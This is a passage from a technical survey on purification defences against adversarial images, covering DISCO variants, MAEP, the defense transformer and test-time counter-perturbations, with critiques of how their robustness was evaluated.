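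The paper warns that switching at random between modules may fail because one image can fool all of them. But it tested the modules separately, and none of them was DISCO, PuriDefense or IRAD. The attacker also knew the exact classifier behind the purifier, which makes transfer easier.

With those limits, the warning applies most directly to PuriDefense, whose purifiers share a loss, a target and a small set of training attacks, and so are much more alike than a JPEG compressor and a diffusion model. If a single image can fool purifiers as different as those in the 2026 study, an attacker could probably find one that fools six similar purifiers, in any mixture of patches. The same reasoning applies to a chain of unknown length, because every version of it is built from the same network. The case is weaker for IRAD, because its shifts depend on the image and no substitute in the study moved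 pixels. An attacker could still train a copy of IRAD from its public code, and then would not need to rely on transfer between different designs.

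## Training the purifier to aim beyond the clean image

DISCO and PuriDefense both learn to reproduce the clean image. Yeh and colleagues kept DISCO's network but trained it to aim past the clean image, where the classifier is more certain of the right label. They call the route to this target the opposite adversarial path. Budgets are 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

A purified image can look like the original and still carry enough of the attack to change the label, as the first version of HGD showed. If a purifier usually falls a little short of its target, moving the target further from the classifier's decision boundary leaves more room for error.

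### Building the target

PGD moves an image uphill on the classifier's loss. The new target comes from moving the clean image x downhill, using its true label y:

xᵏ = Π( xᵏ⁻¹ − α · sign ∇L(f(xᵏ⁻¹), y) ) for k = 1, …, K, starting from x⁰ = x

This differs from PGD in the minus sign and in the projection Π, which keeps each new point close to the previous one instead of to x, so the target can move further from x with every step. Each of the K steps is a run of seven PGD iterations. If each run can use the full budget, three steps may change a colour value by up to 24 levels out of 255, and seven steps by up to 56.

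The purifier g then learns to turn the attacked image z into this target, with the same L1 loss as DISCO:

minimise over the parameters of g the average of ‖g(z) − xᴷ‖₁

Setting K = 0 gives ordinary DISCO training. Suppose a clean colour value is 125 and the training attack raised it to 131. DISCO learns to return 125. With K = 1, the target might be 119, because raising the value increased the loss and lowering it probably reduces the loss. To first order, the target is the attacked image reflected through the clean one. A purifier can reach this target by finding the attack pattern and subtracting it twice.

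HGD had already learned to overshoot without such a target. Liao and colleagues fitted a line relating the changes their denoisers removed to the changes the attack had added. The slope was below 1 for the denoiser trained on pixels and above 1 for HGD, which was trained on the classifier's outputs. They called HGD an "anti-adversarial transformer".

### How far beyond the clean image

Yeh and colleagues tested four values of K on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The oblivious attacks were PGD on a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, and the BPDA attack used a VGG16.

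| K | Clean accuracy (WideResNet) | Oblivious PGD | Oblivious AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.00% | 73.13% | 85.00% | 47.37% |
| 1 | 91.66% | 86.10% | 88.79% | 56.34% |
| 3 | 90.23% | 82.02% | 86.14% | 59.94% |
| 7 | 89.58% | 56.21% | 69.04% | 52.31% |

One step improves the results in every column, most of all for the ResNet-18, the classifier on which ordinary DISCO did worst. Three steps give the best BPDA score, slightly above the 57.77% that Ho and Vasconcelos measured for a chain of five DISCO stages. Seven steps do worse than ordinary DISCO against both oblivious attacks. Yeh and colleagues compare this drop to the effect of taking too large a step in gradient descent, and used K = 1 from then on.

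The BPDA gains are hard to interpret because BPDA may suit this purifier even less than it suits DISCO. A purifier that subtracts the attack pattern twice would reverse it, so adding 6 to a colour value would lower the output by 6. BPDA would push these patterns in the wrong direction, while an attacker with exact gradients would notice the reversal and add the opposite pattern. It is unknown whether the trained network behaves this way. Yeh and colleagues report no attack with exact gradients on this purifier, although it has the same differentiable network as the single DISCO stage that fell to 0% under AutoAttack on the whole system.

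### Why the experiment with true labels misleads

The idea came from an experiment that used no purifier. Yeh and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images along the opposite path, using their true labels, and classified them with an undefended ResNet-18. One step lowered clean accuracy from 95.16% to 89.94%, but three steps raised it to 98.56% and twenty to 100%. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.18% with no steps to 6.18% with one, 83.64% with three and 100% with twenty.

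These figures are weak evidence of what a purifier can do, because the procedure needs the correct label before it starts. The 100% measures how easily gradient steps can steer the classifier, and they can steer an ordinary one towards almost any label. If someone marked every cat as a lorry and followed the same procedure, the classifier would probably label nearly all of them as lorries.

A purifier in use has no label, so it must infer the direction from the image. In an attacked image, the attack pattern is a clue because it points away from the true class, but a clean image has no such clue. The experiment's results also suggest that one step (K = 1) is harmful and many steps are best, whereas the trained purifier did well with one step and badly with seven. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that the experiment's use of true labels is one reason for it.

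The fall to 89.94% is strange, because lowering the loss for the true label should rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. Chen and Lu (Lu also worked on the opposite-path method) give the same figure, but say they made the images by subtracting a PGD perturbation from clean ones. That differs slightly from moving directly down the loss, because PGD computes its later steps at points already under attack, where the gradients may differ from those near the clean image. Reversing the perturbation therefore doesn't always lower the loss. This could explain the fall, though neither paper includes this explanation.

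### Guiding a diffusion purifier

Yeh and colleagues also used their purifier to guide DiffPure. At each of 100 denoising steps, the new version adds a pull towards the purifier's output:

x ← x + (step from the diffusion model) + η · (g(x) − x), with η = 0.0025

g was retrained on attacked images with varying amounts of added noise, since it now has to process noisy inputs. Each step moves the image only 0.25% of the remaining distance towards g(x). If g(x) stayed the same and the diffusion model changed nothing, 100 steps would cover 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22% of the original distance.

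This combination kept 89.06% accuracy under oblivious AutoAttack, compared with 87.71% for DiffPure. The purifier with K = 1 reached 88.79% without diffusion, so adding diffusion barely improved on the purifier alone in this test.

A second version runs two diffusion paths to make attacks slower. It starts from a fixed set of training images, one per class, which Yeh and colleagues had moved along the opposite path. The defence picks the image whose colours are closest to the input's and recolours the input to match. The original and the recoloured copy then go through diffusion separately. The defence gives the second result the colours of the first and repeats the whole procedure with less noise.

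The table shows adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. DiffAttack is an attack designed for diffusion purifiers.

| Attack | DiffPure accuracy | Two-path accuracy | DiffPure attack time per image | Two-path attack time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 80.92% | 81.25% | 593 s | 6,881 s |
| PGD with EOT | 46.88% | 53.12% | 3,633 s | 22,722 s |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | 93.75% | not reported | 20,397 s |

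The second path makes the PGD attack about six times slower, at over six hours per image, but does little for accuracy. The scores of 46.88% and 53.12% correspond to 30 and 34 correct answers out of 64, the batch size Yeh and colleagues used for some of their other tests. If these results also come from 64 images, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. By comparison, *ADBM* (2024) evaluated DiffPure with three runs of an adaptive attack on 512 images.

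The 93.75% is not a sign of robustness either because, as Yeh and colleagues explain, DiffAttack computes its gradient through only one of the two paths and so ignores part of the defence. Attack time is also a weak obstacle, as with chained DISCO stages, and the defence takes longer to run too. In a separate timing test, purification took 73 seconds with two paths and 35 seconds with DiffPure.

Yeh and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated their method's robustness because they only approximated the gradients. They used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the diffusion process. Lee and Kim had pointed out that its results depend on the numerical solver. Yeh and colleagues improved the approximation by applying it separately at each of the 100 steps, which cut DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack from 76.56% to 64.06% on 64 images.

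Gradient checkpointing makes exact gradients feasible here too, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it on a whole diffusion purifier and its classifier. Randomness can also hide weaknesses. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's score on CIFAR-10 fell further, from 46.84% to 16.8%, when evaluators also controlled the randomness. A real attacker would not usually have that control, but the drop shows how much of the remaining robustness came from chance variation.

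### Why clean images change too

Chen and Lu explain DISCO's lower clean accuracy by its training, which uses only attacked inputs. Let δ be the perturbation in an attacked image. The purifier learns to subtract it. A clean image is very similar to its attacked version, so Chen and Lu assume that the purifier makes nearly the same correction to both:

g(x) − x ≈ g(x + δ) − (x + δ) ≈ −δ

The classifier then receives roughly x − δ instead of x. To check the argument, Chen and Lu compare the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images (95.16%) with its accuracy on images with δ subtracted (89.94%), both from the true-label experiment. They treat the first figure as the accuracy after purifying attacked images and the second as the accuracy after purifying clean ones. But neither measurement used a purifier, and their use of the first figure assumes perfect purification.

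A purifier does not necessarily apply the same correction to similar images. If one attack raises a colour value by 8 and another lowers it by 8, no single correction can undo both, so a purifier that handles both must react to small differences in its input. It could also learn to recognise when an image has not been attacked.

Chen and Lu's own results confirm this. They trained a purifier with a second loss term, ‖g(x) − x‖₁, which penalises changes to clean images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.74%, compared with 94.78% without a defence. Accuracy under oblivious AutoAttack was 82.73%, compared with 85.33% for DISCO. They describe this version as worse than DISCO, although its average of clean and robust accuracy is higher (88.73% compared with 87.29%).

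DISCO alters clean images, seemingly because nothing in its training teaches it to leave them unchanged, which is a weaker form of their explanation. HGD was also trained without clean inputs, but it lost only about half a point of clean accuracy. Liao and colleagues had varied the attack budget in its training between 1/255 and 16/255, so the training included almost clean images, whereas DISCO was trained only on attacks with a budget of 8/255.

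### MAEP, a purifier trained on half-hidden images

Chen and Lu's own purifier, the masked autoencoder purifier (MAEP), hides parts of the image during training. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in the missing patches of an image from the visible ones. MAEP does this with attacked images:

1. Divide the attacked image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels and hide a random half of them.
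2. Predict the whole image from the visible patches.
3. Compare the prediction with the clean image, in both the visible and the hidden patches.

The first part of the loss teaches the network to remove an attack from what it sees, and the second teaches it to infer what it cannot see. Let M be a mask that is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. Each pixel belongs to exactly one of the two parts, so with the L1 norm their sum is simply

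‖x − g(M ⊙ z)‖₁

This is DISCO's loss with half of the input hidden. In use, MAEP receives the complete image.

| Test set | Undefended, clean | DISCO, clean | DISCO, AutoAttack | MAEP, clean | MAEP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 89.26% | 85.33% | 92.30% | 88.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.66% | 69.78% | 76.91% | 73.67% | 76.22% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 80.85% | 77.54% | 70.44% | 77.97% | 73.94% |

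MAEP beats DISCO by about three points on CIFAR-10, both with and without an attack. Masking may be the reason, but MAEP also uses a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. MAEP alters clean images much less than diffusion purifiers do. On ImageNet, its outputs scored 34.80 dB for similarity to the originals, compared with 25.50 dB for DiffPure, so MAEP's mean squared error was about 8.5 times smaller. When Chen and Lu changed the colours of ImageNet pictures, diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP did.

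All of these attacks were oblivious. Chen and Lu call this a "practical" setting and say they followed DiffPure's non-adaptive evaluation. DiffPure is an odd precedent, since its main published scores came from attacks that included the purifier, and Lee and Kim credit it with helping to establish such tests. Oblivious attacks are more defensible for Chen and Lu's main question, how much purifiers harm a classifier on unfamiliar images, but they don't show that MAEP is secure. An attack with exact gradients would be easy to run, because MAEP in use is an ordinary differentiable network with no random masking.

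### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

On CIFAR-100, the classifier with DISCO labels 76.91% of attacked images correctly but only 69.78% of clean ones. An attacker could leave every image unchanged, so the true robust accuracy is at most 69.78%. The attack that produced the 76.91% figure is therefore helping the defence.

Ho and Vasconcelos had already measured similar results on CIFAR-100. Their DISCO had 72.07% clean accuracy and scored higher under seven of the ten individual attacks, including 74.51% under PGD and 77.33% under PGD with an automatic step size. Under AutoAttack, however, it scored 67.93%, below its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DISCO's scores under AutoAttack and PGD with an automatic step size are nearly equal, so Chen and Lu's 76.91% is closer to the expected score than 67.93% is.

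Chen and Lu suggest that the purifiers have mainly learned to map attacked images to clean ones, so that clean images are the less familiar input. An older explanation is label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the true label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes this effect in a classifier trained on FGSM images, which correctly labelled 76.6% of clean ImageNet pictures but 88.7% of pictures attacked with FGSM at 8/255. FGSM's single step produces patterns regular enough for a network to learn which label each came from.

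Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the patterns became less predictable. They advise against testing with FGSM based on true labels, and regard an attack that raises accuracy above the clean level as defective. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use true labels. It attributes this to training on one-step attacks, which reshapes the loss so that a step meant to raise it can lower it. Higher accuracy on attacked images therefore does not prove that labels have leaked.

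For DISCO on CIFAR-100, label leaking is the less likely explanation. DISCO's loss contains no labels, and the classifier behind it never trained on attacked images, so neither could have learned which pattern goes with which label. DISCO's inflated scores come from attacks with many steps, while FGSM lowers its accuracy to 50.40%, the reverse of what Kurakin and colleagues found. The 76.91% is also still below the undefended classifier's 81.66% on clean images, so DISCO could reach it just by removing most attacks well and damaging clean images more. The leaking classifier, by contrast, scored ten points above an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on clean images.

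Chen and Lu's explanation is incomplete because it applies equally to CIFAR-10, where both DISCO and MAEP do better on clean images than on attacked ones. Their supporting figures, 95.16% and 89.94%, also come from CIFAR-10. Ho and Vasconcelos made the CIFAR-100 training attacks with a WideResNet-28, the same kind of network as the test classifier, but used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. When Chen and Lu protected the CIFAR-100 classifier with a DISCO trained on CIFAR-10, the anomaly disappeared, with clean accuracy at 72.50% and accuracy under attack at 69.22%. Training on attacks against the same kind of network as the test classifier might therefore contribute to the anomaly. It can't be the whole explanation, since DISCO did poorly on CIFAR-10 when a ResNet-18 was used for both training and testing.

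Label leaking is more plausible for purifiers trained with labels, such as IRAD, which has unusually high FGSM scores. Liao and colleagues trained one version of their denoiser on the true labels, and it scored 75.8% on attacked images and 74.9% on clean ones. Their two versions trained without labels did slightly better on clean images.

The opposite-path purifier lies between these cases. Its loss compares only pixels, but the true label determines the target image, and the attack pattern helps the purifier find that target. Some of its gain against oblivious attacks may therefore come from information that the attacker supplies. One could test this by attacking each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which would make the pattern a less direct guide to the true class.

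## Learning to rotate, shift and scale an attacked image back

DISCO and PuriDefense predict new colours for an image's pixels without moving the image. Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, built a purifier that also rotates, shifts and rescales the whole image before it reaches the classifier. The "transformer" in its name is the spatial transformer, an older image-processing module, not the transformer network used in language models. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with this purifier labels 91.06% of PGD images correctly if the attacker ignores the purifier. On CIFAR-100, it labels almost no images correctly when PGD targets the classifier and purifier together.

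### Why moving the picture might help

As with IRAD, the idea is that an attack tuned to exact pixel positions may fail once those positions change. Li and colleagues add that adversarial images tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so a small change could move them back across it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation* relies on the same fragility, describing attacked images as usually sensitive to rotation and shifting and normal images as generally immune. A detector based on this difference caught nearly 99% of attacked images in oblivious tests.

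Classifiers tolerate only small movements of normal images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated clean CIFAR-10 images by a random angle of up to 30° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, which lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92.62% to 60.93%. Li and colleagues tried harsher random transformations, which lowered clean accuracy from 93.51% to 36.98% and raised accuracy under PGD-10 (PGD with ten steps) from zero to only 23.39%. The defense transformer therefore uses a network to choose the transformation for each image.

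### From six numbers to a moved picture

The attacked image first passes through a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The U-Net changes pixel values, and its design comes from the denoiser HGD. Its output goes to a spatial transformer network, which Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, invented so that a classifier could crop or straighten its own input. It has three parts:

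1. A localisation network looks at the image and returns six numbers, which form a 2 × 3 matrix.
2. A grid generator uses the matrix to work out, for each output pixel, which point of the input supplies its colour.
3. A sampler computes the colour at that point by bilinear interpolation.

For an output pixel at horizontal position u and vertical position v, the input point is

u′ = θ₁₁u + θ₁₂v + θ₁₃
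v′ = θ₂₁u + θ₂₂v + θ₂₃

Coordinates run from −1 to 1, as in DISCO, with v increasing downwards. In a CIFAR-10 image, the pixel in row 10, column 20 has u = 0.281 and v = −0.344. Suppose the localisation network returns this matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.17 | 0.98 | −0.10 |

Then

u′ = 0.98 × 0.281 − 0.17 × (−0.344) + 0.05 ≈ 0.384
v′ = 0.17 × 0.281 + 0.98 × (−0.344) − 0.10 ≈ −0.389

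One pixel is 0.0625 wide in these units, so the colour comes from row 9.275, column 21.645. That point lies between four pixels. If their red values are 120 and 130 in row 9 and 110 and 124 in row 10, the sampler returns

0.725 × (0.355 × 120 + 0.645 × 130) + 0.275 × (0.355 × 110 + 0.645 × 124) ≈ 124.4

This matrix turns the whole picture about 10° anticlockwise and shifts it by roughly one or two pixels. Li and colleagues write the formula in the opposite direction, from a point in the attacked image to its new place in the output, which would make the same matrix turn the picture clockwise. But they use the architecture of Jaderberg and colleagues, so their code probably works in the direction shown here.

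The sampler has a usable gradient. In the example, moving the sampling point to the right would raise the red value at a rate of 0.725 × 10 + 0.275 × 14 = 11.1 levels per pixel. Training relies on this slope to adjust the localisation network's six numbers, and an attacker can use it too.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested their module on distorted handwritten digits, using only class labels for training. On rotated digits, it lowered a convolutional network's error rate from 1.2% to 0.7%. Those digits had a visible tilt to correct, but an image attacked with PGD is already upright. Rotating it adds a distortion, which helps only if it disrupts the attack more than it impairs classification.

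### Training on the classifier's answers

The U-Net and the spatial transformer train together, while the classifier f stays frozen. Let g be the purifier, zᵢⱼ the version of image i made with attack j, and yᵢ the true label. Training solves

minimise over the parameters of g the average of L(f(g(zᵢⱼ)), yᵢ) over all images i and attacks j

where L is cross-entropy. On the CIFAR datasets, the training attacks were FGSM, an iterated FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack; the last two search for the smallest change that flips the label. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used only FGSM. They also tried a penalty on large weights, but the strongest version cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.91% to 80.39%, so they left it out.

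The loss never compares the purifier's output with a clean image, although they describe the purifier as pulling images back to the distribution of clean data. The loss only requires the output to get the right label, so the U-Net can add a pattern that favours the right class, as HGD had learned to do.

The training set contains no clean images. The purifier lowers accuracy on clean images from 93.51% to 90.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.08% to 67.22% on CIFAR-100.

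### What the existence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to show that a suitable transformation exists. It concerns a single layer h of the classifier, made up of a convolution, a step that sets negative values to zero, and pooling. For a clean image x, its attacked version z and an affine transformation a, the theorem states

‖h(a(z)) − h(x)‖₁ ≤ L·S·‖x‖∞ + ‖z − x‖∞

Here L is a constant that depends on the convolution's weights, S is the image size and ‖x‖∞ is the largest colour value in the image. The paper concludes that a defensive transformation exists when the right-hand side can be small enough.

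Suppose the classifier gives the right label to every image whose layer output lies within a distance r of the clean image's output. The theorem then guarantees the right label if the right-hand side of its bound is below r. With a budget of 8/255, the attack adds at most about 0.03 to that side. The other term is much larger unless L is tiny. If S counts pixels, S is 1,024 for a CIFAR image, and a single fully bright pixel makes ‖x‖∞ equal to 1, so L would have to be below r/1,024.

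More seriously, the right-hand side does not include the transformation a. The bound is the same for a 10° rotation, a 3-pixel shift and the transformation that changes nothing. If the bound were below r, the attacked image would get the right label without any defence, and so would not be adversarial. Unless the theorem has some unstated condition on a, the bound can never be below r for an image that needs the defence.

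The Gaussian filters in the analysis come from *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (Sundaramoorthi and Wang, 2019), which proved that shifting an image by a distance |s| changes the average-pooled output of such a layer by at most C·|s|. C is the product of the pixel count, the largest colour value, the largest weight and a constant for the smoothness of the filters. The term L·S·‖x‖∞ looks like this bound without the factor |s|. Restoring |s| wouldn't fix the argument, because the bound would then be smallest when the image isn't shifted.

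Sundaramoorthi and Wang wanted to show that shifting an image changes a network's output little, but a purifier needs a shift that changes it enough to flip the label. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the change, so it cannot show that such a shift exists. A finding cited in their introduction supports the defence better: moving an image by one pixel changes the label with 30% probability in modern convolutional networks.

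The 2021 abstract claims to verify the existence of these transformations "theoretically and empirically". The abstract of the journal version, *Learning defense transformations for counterattacking adversarial examples* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), claims only empirical verification.

### A search that knows the answer

Li and colleagues applied random affine transformations to CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts per image, and stopped as soon as the classifier gave the right label. With enough attempts, accuracy became very high on both clean and attacked images. But this stopping rule requires the true label, as the opposite-path experiment did.

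Success in this test is also easy. A classifier that guessed at random among the ten classes would have a 99.997% chance of picking the right one at least once in 100 attempts. The real classifier got 23.39% of PGD-10 images right after one random transformation. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 93% of images. The real figure for ten attempts is probably lower because some images are harder than others, but with 1,000 attempts, luck could still account for many successes.

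The same kind of search can make clean images fail. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each CIFAR-10 image, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every combination. Accuracy fell from 92.62% to 2.80%. By the standard of the existence experiment, nearly every clean image therefore also has an "attack transformation". Small rotations and shifts can correct a wrong label or make a correct one wrong, and the purifier has to select one that helps without access to the true label.

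Learning to rotate, shift and scale an attacked image back may be hard. When Engstrom and colleagues used 200 gradient steps to search for rotations and shifts that fool a classifier, accuracy fell only to 62.69%, while the worst of ten random tries lowered it to 20.13%. Gradient search gets stuck in the loss's many local maxima, and the angles that fool a classifier are scattered over the range. If the angles that help are scattered too, the localisation network has to predict a narrow range of angles from a single pass over the image. The comparison isn't exact, because the network learns from a whole training set instead of searching separately for each image.

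### Attacks that bend the picture

Li and colleagues wanted one defence against many kinds of attack, including some that move pixels instead of adding a pattern to them. They tested two such attacks, stAdv and ADef.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv. It gives each pixel its own displacement (Δu, Δv) and samples the picture at the displaced points, using the same bilinear sampler as a spatial transformer. The attack chooses the displacements that minimise

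L_adv + 0.05 · L_flow

L_adv measures how far the attacker's chosen class scores below the top-scoring class. L_flow adds up √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²) over all neighbouring pixels p and q, so it penalises uneven movement. It is zero when the whole picture shifts sideways and large when one pixel moves away from its neighbours. The attack succeeded on 99.56% of images against one CIFAR-10 classifier and 98.84% against another.

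The ADef attack (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) works in rounds. Each round estimates the smallest pixel displacements that would make a wrong class score as high as the right one, smooths them and applies them. The attack stops when the label changes. Moving a pixel has the most effect where colours change sharply, so ADef mainly shifts edges. Where a colour value rises from 60 to 180 over one pixel, a shift of half a pixel changes it by 60 levels, far more than the usual limit of 8.

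ADef fooled a ResNet-101 on 99.78% of the ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. It needed about four rounds. The largest displacement in an image averaged 0.56 pixels, and the largest colour change averaged 48 levels out of 255. Alaifari and colleagues also showed that robustness to one kind of attack need not carry over to another. After they trained handwritten-digit classifiers on ADef images, PGD still succeeded every time.

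### Scores against attackers who ignore the purifier

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 classifier. BaRT is an earlier defence that applies a random combination of image transformations.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | stAdv | ADef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.51% | 21.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 4.25% |
| BaRT | 81.48% | 79.53% | 83.35% | 82.91% | 81.34% | 81.21% |
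| HGD | 93.23% | 90.24% | 89.27% | 90.51% | 44.71% | 82.57% |
| Defense transformer | 90.41% | 92.34% | 91.06% | 90.59% | 85.59% | 86.94% |

The defense transformer beats HGD by 41 points under stAdv but by at most two under PGD, and HGD is nearly three points better on clean images. Neither purifier had trained on stAdv or ADef images. However, BaRT loses hardly any accuracy under stAdv, so a defence doesn't need a learned transformation to withstand this attack.

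The defense transformer's advantage over HGD nearly disappears on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, it scored 74.71% under PGD-100 and 61.15% under stAdv, compared with 73.86% and 59.45% for HGD. With two other classifiers, its lead was less than 0.3 points under PGD-100 and at most 1.4 points under stAdv. HGD's collapse under stAdv on CIFAR-10 is apparently not a general weakness of denoisers. However, stAdv may also have been weaker on ImageNet, which can't be ruled out because the comparison gives no scores for the undefended classifiers.

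With the purifier, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 67.33% under PGD-10, 59.01% under stAdv and 61.76% under ADef. Under FGSM it was 75.54%, higher than the undefended classifier's 71.08% on clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that the purifier corrects some images that the classifier got wrong even when clean. Label leaking could also explain the result, because the purifier was trained on FGSM images together with their true labels.

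In a two-dimensional demonstration, every attacked point returns to its correct class, which looks better than any of these results. But the plot shows attacked points from only one of the two classes, so a purifier that sent every point to that class would look just as good.

### Unfamiliar attacks and classifiers

Li and colleagues also tested three oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10 that were absent from training:

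| Attack | HGD | Defense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional attack (applies one function to all the colours) | 9.00% | 63.50% |
| EOT | 20.72% | 50.71% |
| One-pixel attack | 53.59% | 64.83% |

The defense transformer does much better than HGD, but its accuracy on attacked images is 26 to 40 points below its accuracy on clean ones. The EOT result matters most for the argument behind the defence, which is supposed to exploit the fragility of adversarial images. This version of EOT averages gradients over random transformations of the image, so the finished image lacks that fragility and keeps fooling the classifier when someone transforms it. Such images can defeat the defence about half the time, even though the attacker has no access to it and only needs to suspect that the image will be transformed.

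The defense transformer was also trained on attacks against the ResNet-56 and tested on attacks against a VGG16. Its accuracy was 81.01% under PGD-10 and 80.64% under stAdv, ten and five points lower than with the original classifier. HGD scored 68.96% and 31.62%. On CIFAR-100, the defense transformer's lead over HGD grew as the PGD budget increased.

### How much the affine step contributes

Without the U-Net, the spatial transformer alone had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 64.18% under PGD-10, 57.18% under FGSM, 73.76% under stAdv and 78.81% on clean images. Replacing the U-Net with an autoencoder gave 65.47% under PGD-10 and lowered clean accuracy to 70.06%. The complete purifier reached 91.06% under PGD-10, so the U-Net adds about 27 points.

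Li and colleagues attribute this to the U-Net helping to find a good transformation, since the original spatial transformer network is very shallow. A simpler explanation is that the U-Net removes most of the attack by itself. Testing the U-Net without the spatial transformer would distinguish between the two explanations, but their ablation doesn't include that test.

HGD is the closest substitute because it uses the same U-Net design but doesn't rotate, shift or scale the image. It scored 89.27% under PGD-10, within two points of the complete purifier. Its loss is different, but the version that Liao and colleagues trained on the true labels is essentially the defense transformer without its affine step. That version scored 75.8% on attacked ImageNet images, close to the defense transformer's 74 to 75% under PGD-100, although the classifier and attacks were different. Both comparisons suggest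 that the affine step adds little against pixel attacks.

The affine step probably does more against stAdv. The spatial transformer alone beat HGD by 29 points, although it was trained only on attacks that change pixel values. An affine matrix has six numbers, too few to reverse the 2,048 that stAdv uses for a CIFAR image (two for each pixel). More likely, resampling the image disturbed the attack, which depends on precise positions. The blur from bilinear interpolation may be enough to do this, since a similar blur accounted for most of the protection in the simple shifts that preceded IRAD. A fixed half-pixel shift would be an informative baseline, because it would blur the image without any learned component.

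### The inventors' own adaptive attack

Li and colleagues also attacked the purifier and the ResNet-56 together on CIFAR-100. For PGD, they followed the attack that Athalye and Carlini used on HGD.

| Adaptive attack | HGD | Defense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-100, 4/255 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| PGD-100, 8/255 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| stAdv | 0.69% | 1.76% |
| ADef | 9.52% | 11.06% |

Without a purifier, the classifier's accuracy was 0.03% under PGD-100, 0.68% under stAdv and 9.88% under ADef. The defence therefore adds about one percentage point against stAdv and ADef, the two attacks that move pixels, and nothing against PGD. The 11.06% accuracy under ADef is mostly due to the attack's limits, since it fails on about as many images when the classifier is undefended.

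Li and colleagues acknowledge that the purifier is vulnerable to such attacks, but call it more robust than HGD because it withstands attacks on more images. Of 10,000 test images, it gets 107 more right than HGD under stAdv and 154 more under ADef. Under PGD at 4/255, it gets one right and HGD gets six.

The purifier fails this way because it is fixed and differentiable, like a single DISCO stage. An attacker using PGD can therefore calculate how a change in colour will alter the six numbers, how those numbers will move the picture and what input the classifier will then receive.

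No outside team seems to have published an attack on the defense transformer by the end of 2026. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined defences that optimise at test time, whereas the defense transformer applies a network with fixed weights. The main evidence about its security is therefore the inventors' own test. This test is more convincing than most self-tests, because the inventors had no reason to understate their method's robustness and a better attack could only lower the scores further. They ran it only on CIFAR-100, but the same attack would work in the same way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report no query attacks on the protected system, so it is unknown how well the defense transformer resists an attacker who sees only the system's outputs.

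## Counter-perturbations computed at test time

The defense transformer runs every image through the same fixed network. Other defences solve a small optimisation problem for each incoming image, much as PGD does, and add the resulting counter-perturbation to the image before classifying it. The defender doesn't know the true label, which makes it hard to choose what to optimise. The anti-adversary layer uses the classifier's predicted label, hedge defence uses all the labels at once, and contrastive reversal compares altered copies of the image without any labels. Later counterattacks for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, take a similar approach. Scores are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

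### Raising confidence in the predicted label

An attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a layer that pushes the other way. It first records the predicted label ŷ, the class with the highest score for the incoming image x. It then looks for the counter-perturbation γ that makes the classifier most confident in that label:

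minimise L(f(x + γ), ŷ) over γ

The layer starts from γ = 0 and takes two steps of

γ ← γ − 0.15 · sign ∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ)

This defence needs no training and works with any classifier that has gradients. Unlike PGD, it doesn't project the result back into a small range. Two steps can therefore change a colour value by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the attacker's budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031.

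Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to five adversarially trained classifiers and ran AutoAttack on each combination. The layer raised accuracy by about 19 points on average. The highest accuracy was 79.21%, with a classifier called AWP that scored 60.53% without the layer. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%. With smaller steps, the layer raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy after 10,000 queries of the NES attack from 4.8% to 72.7%.

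### A classifier with one input value

Suppose a picture consists of a single number t, and a classifier gives it a score of t for "cat", 1.1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The probability of "cat" is then

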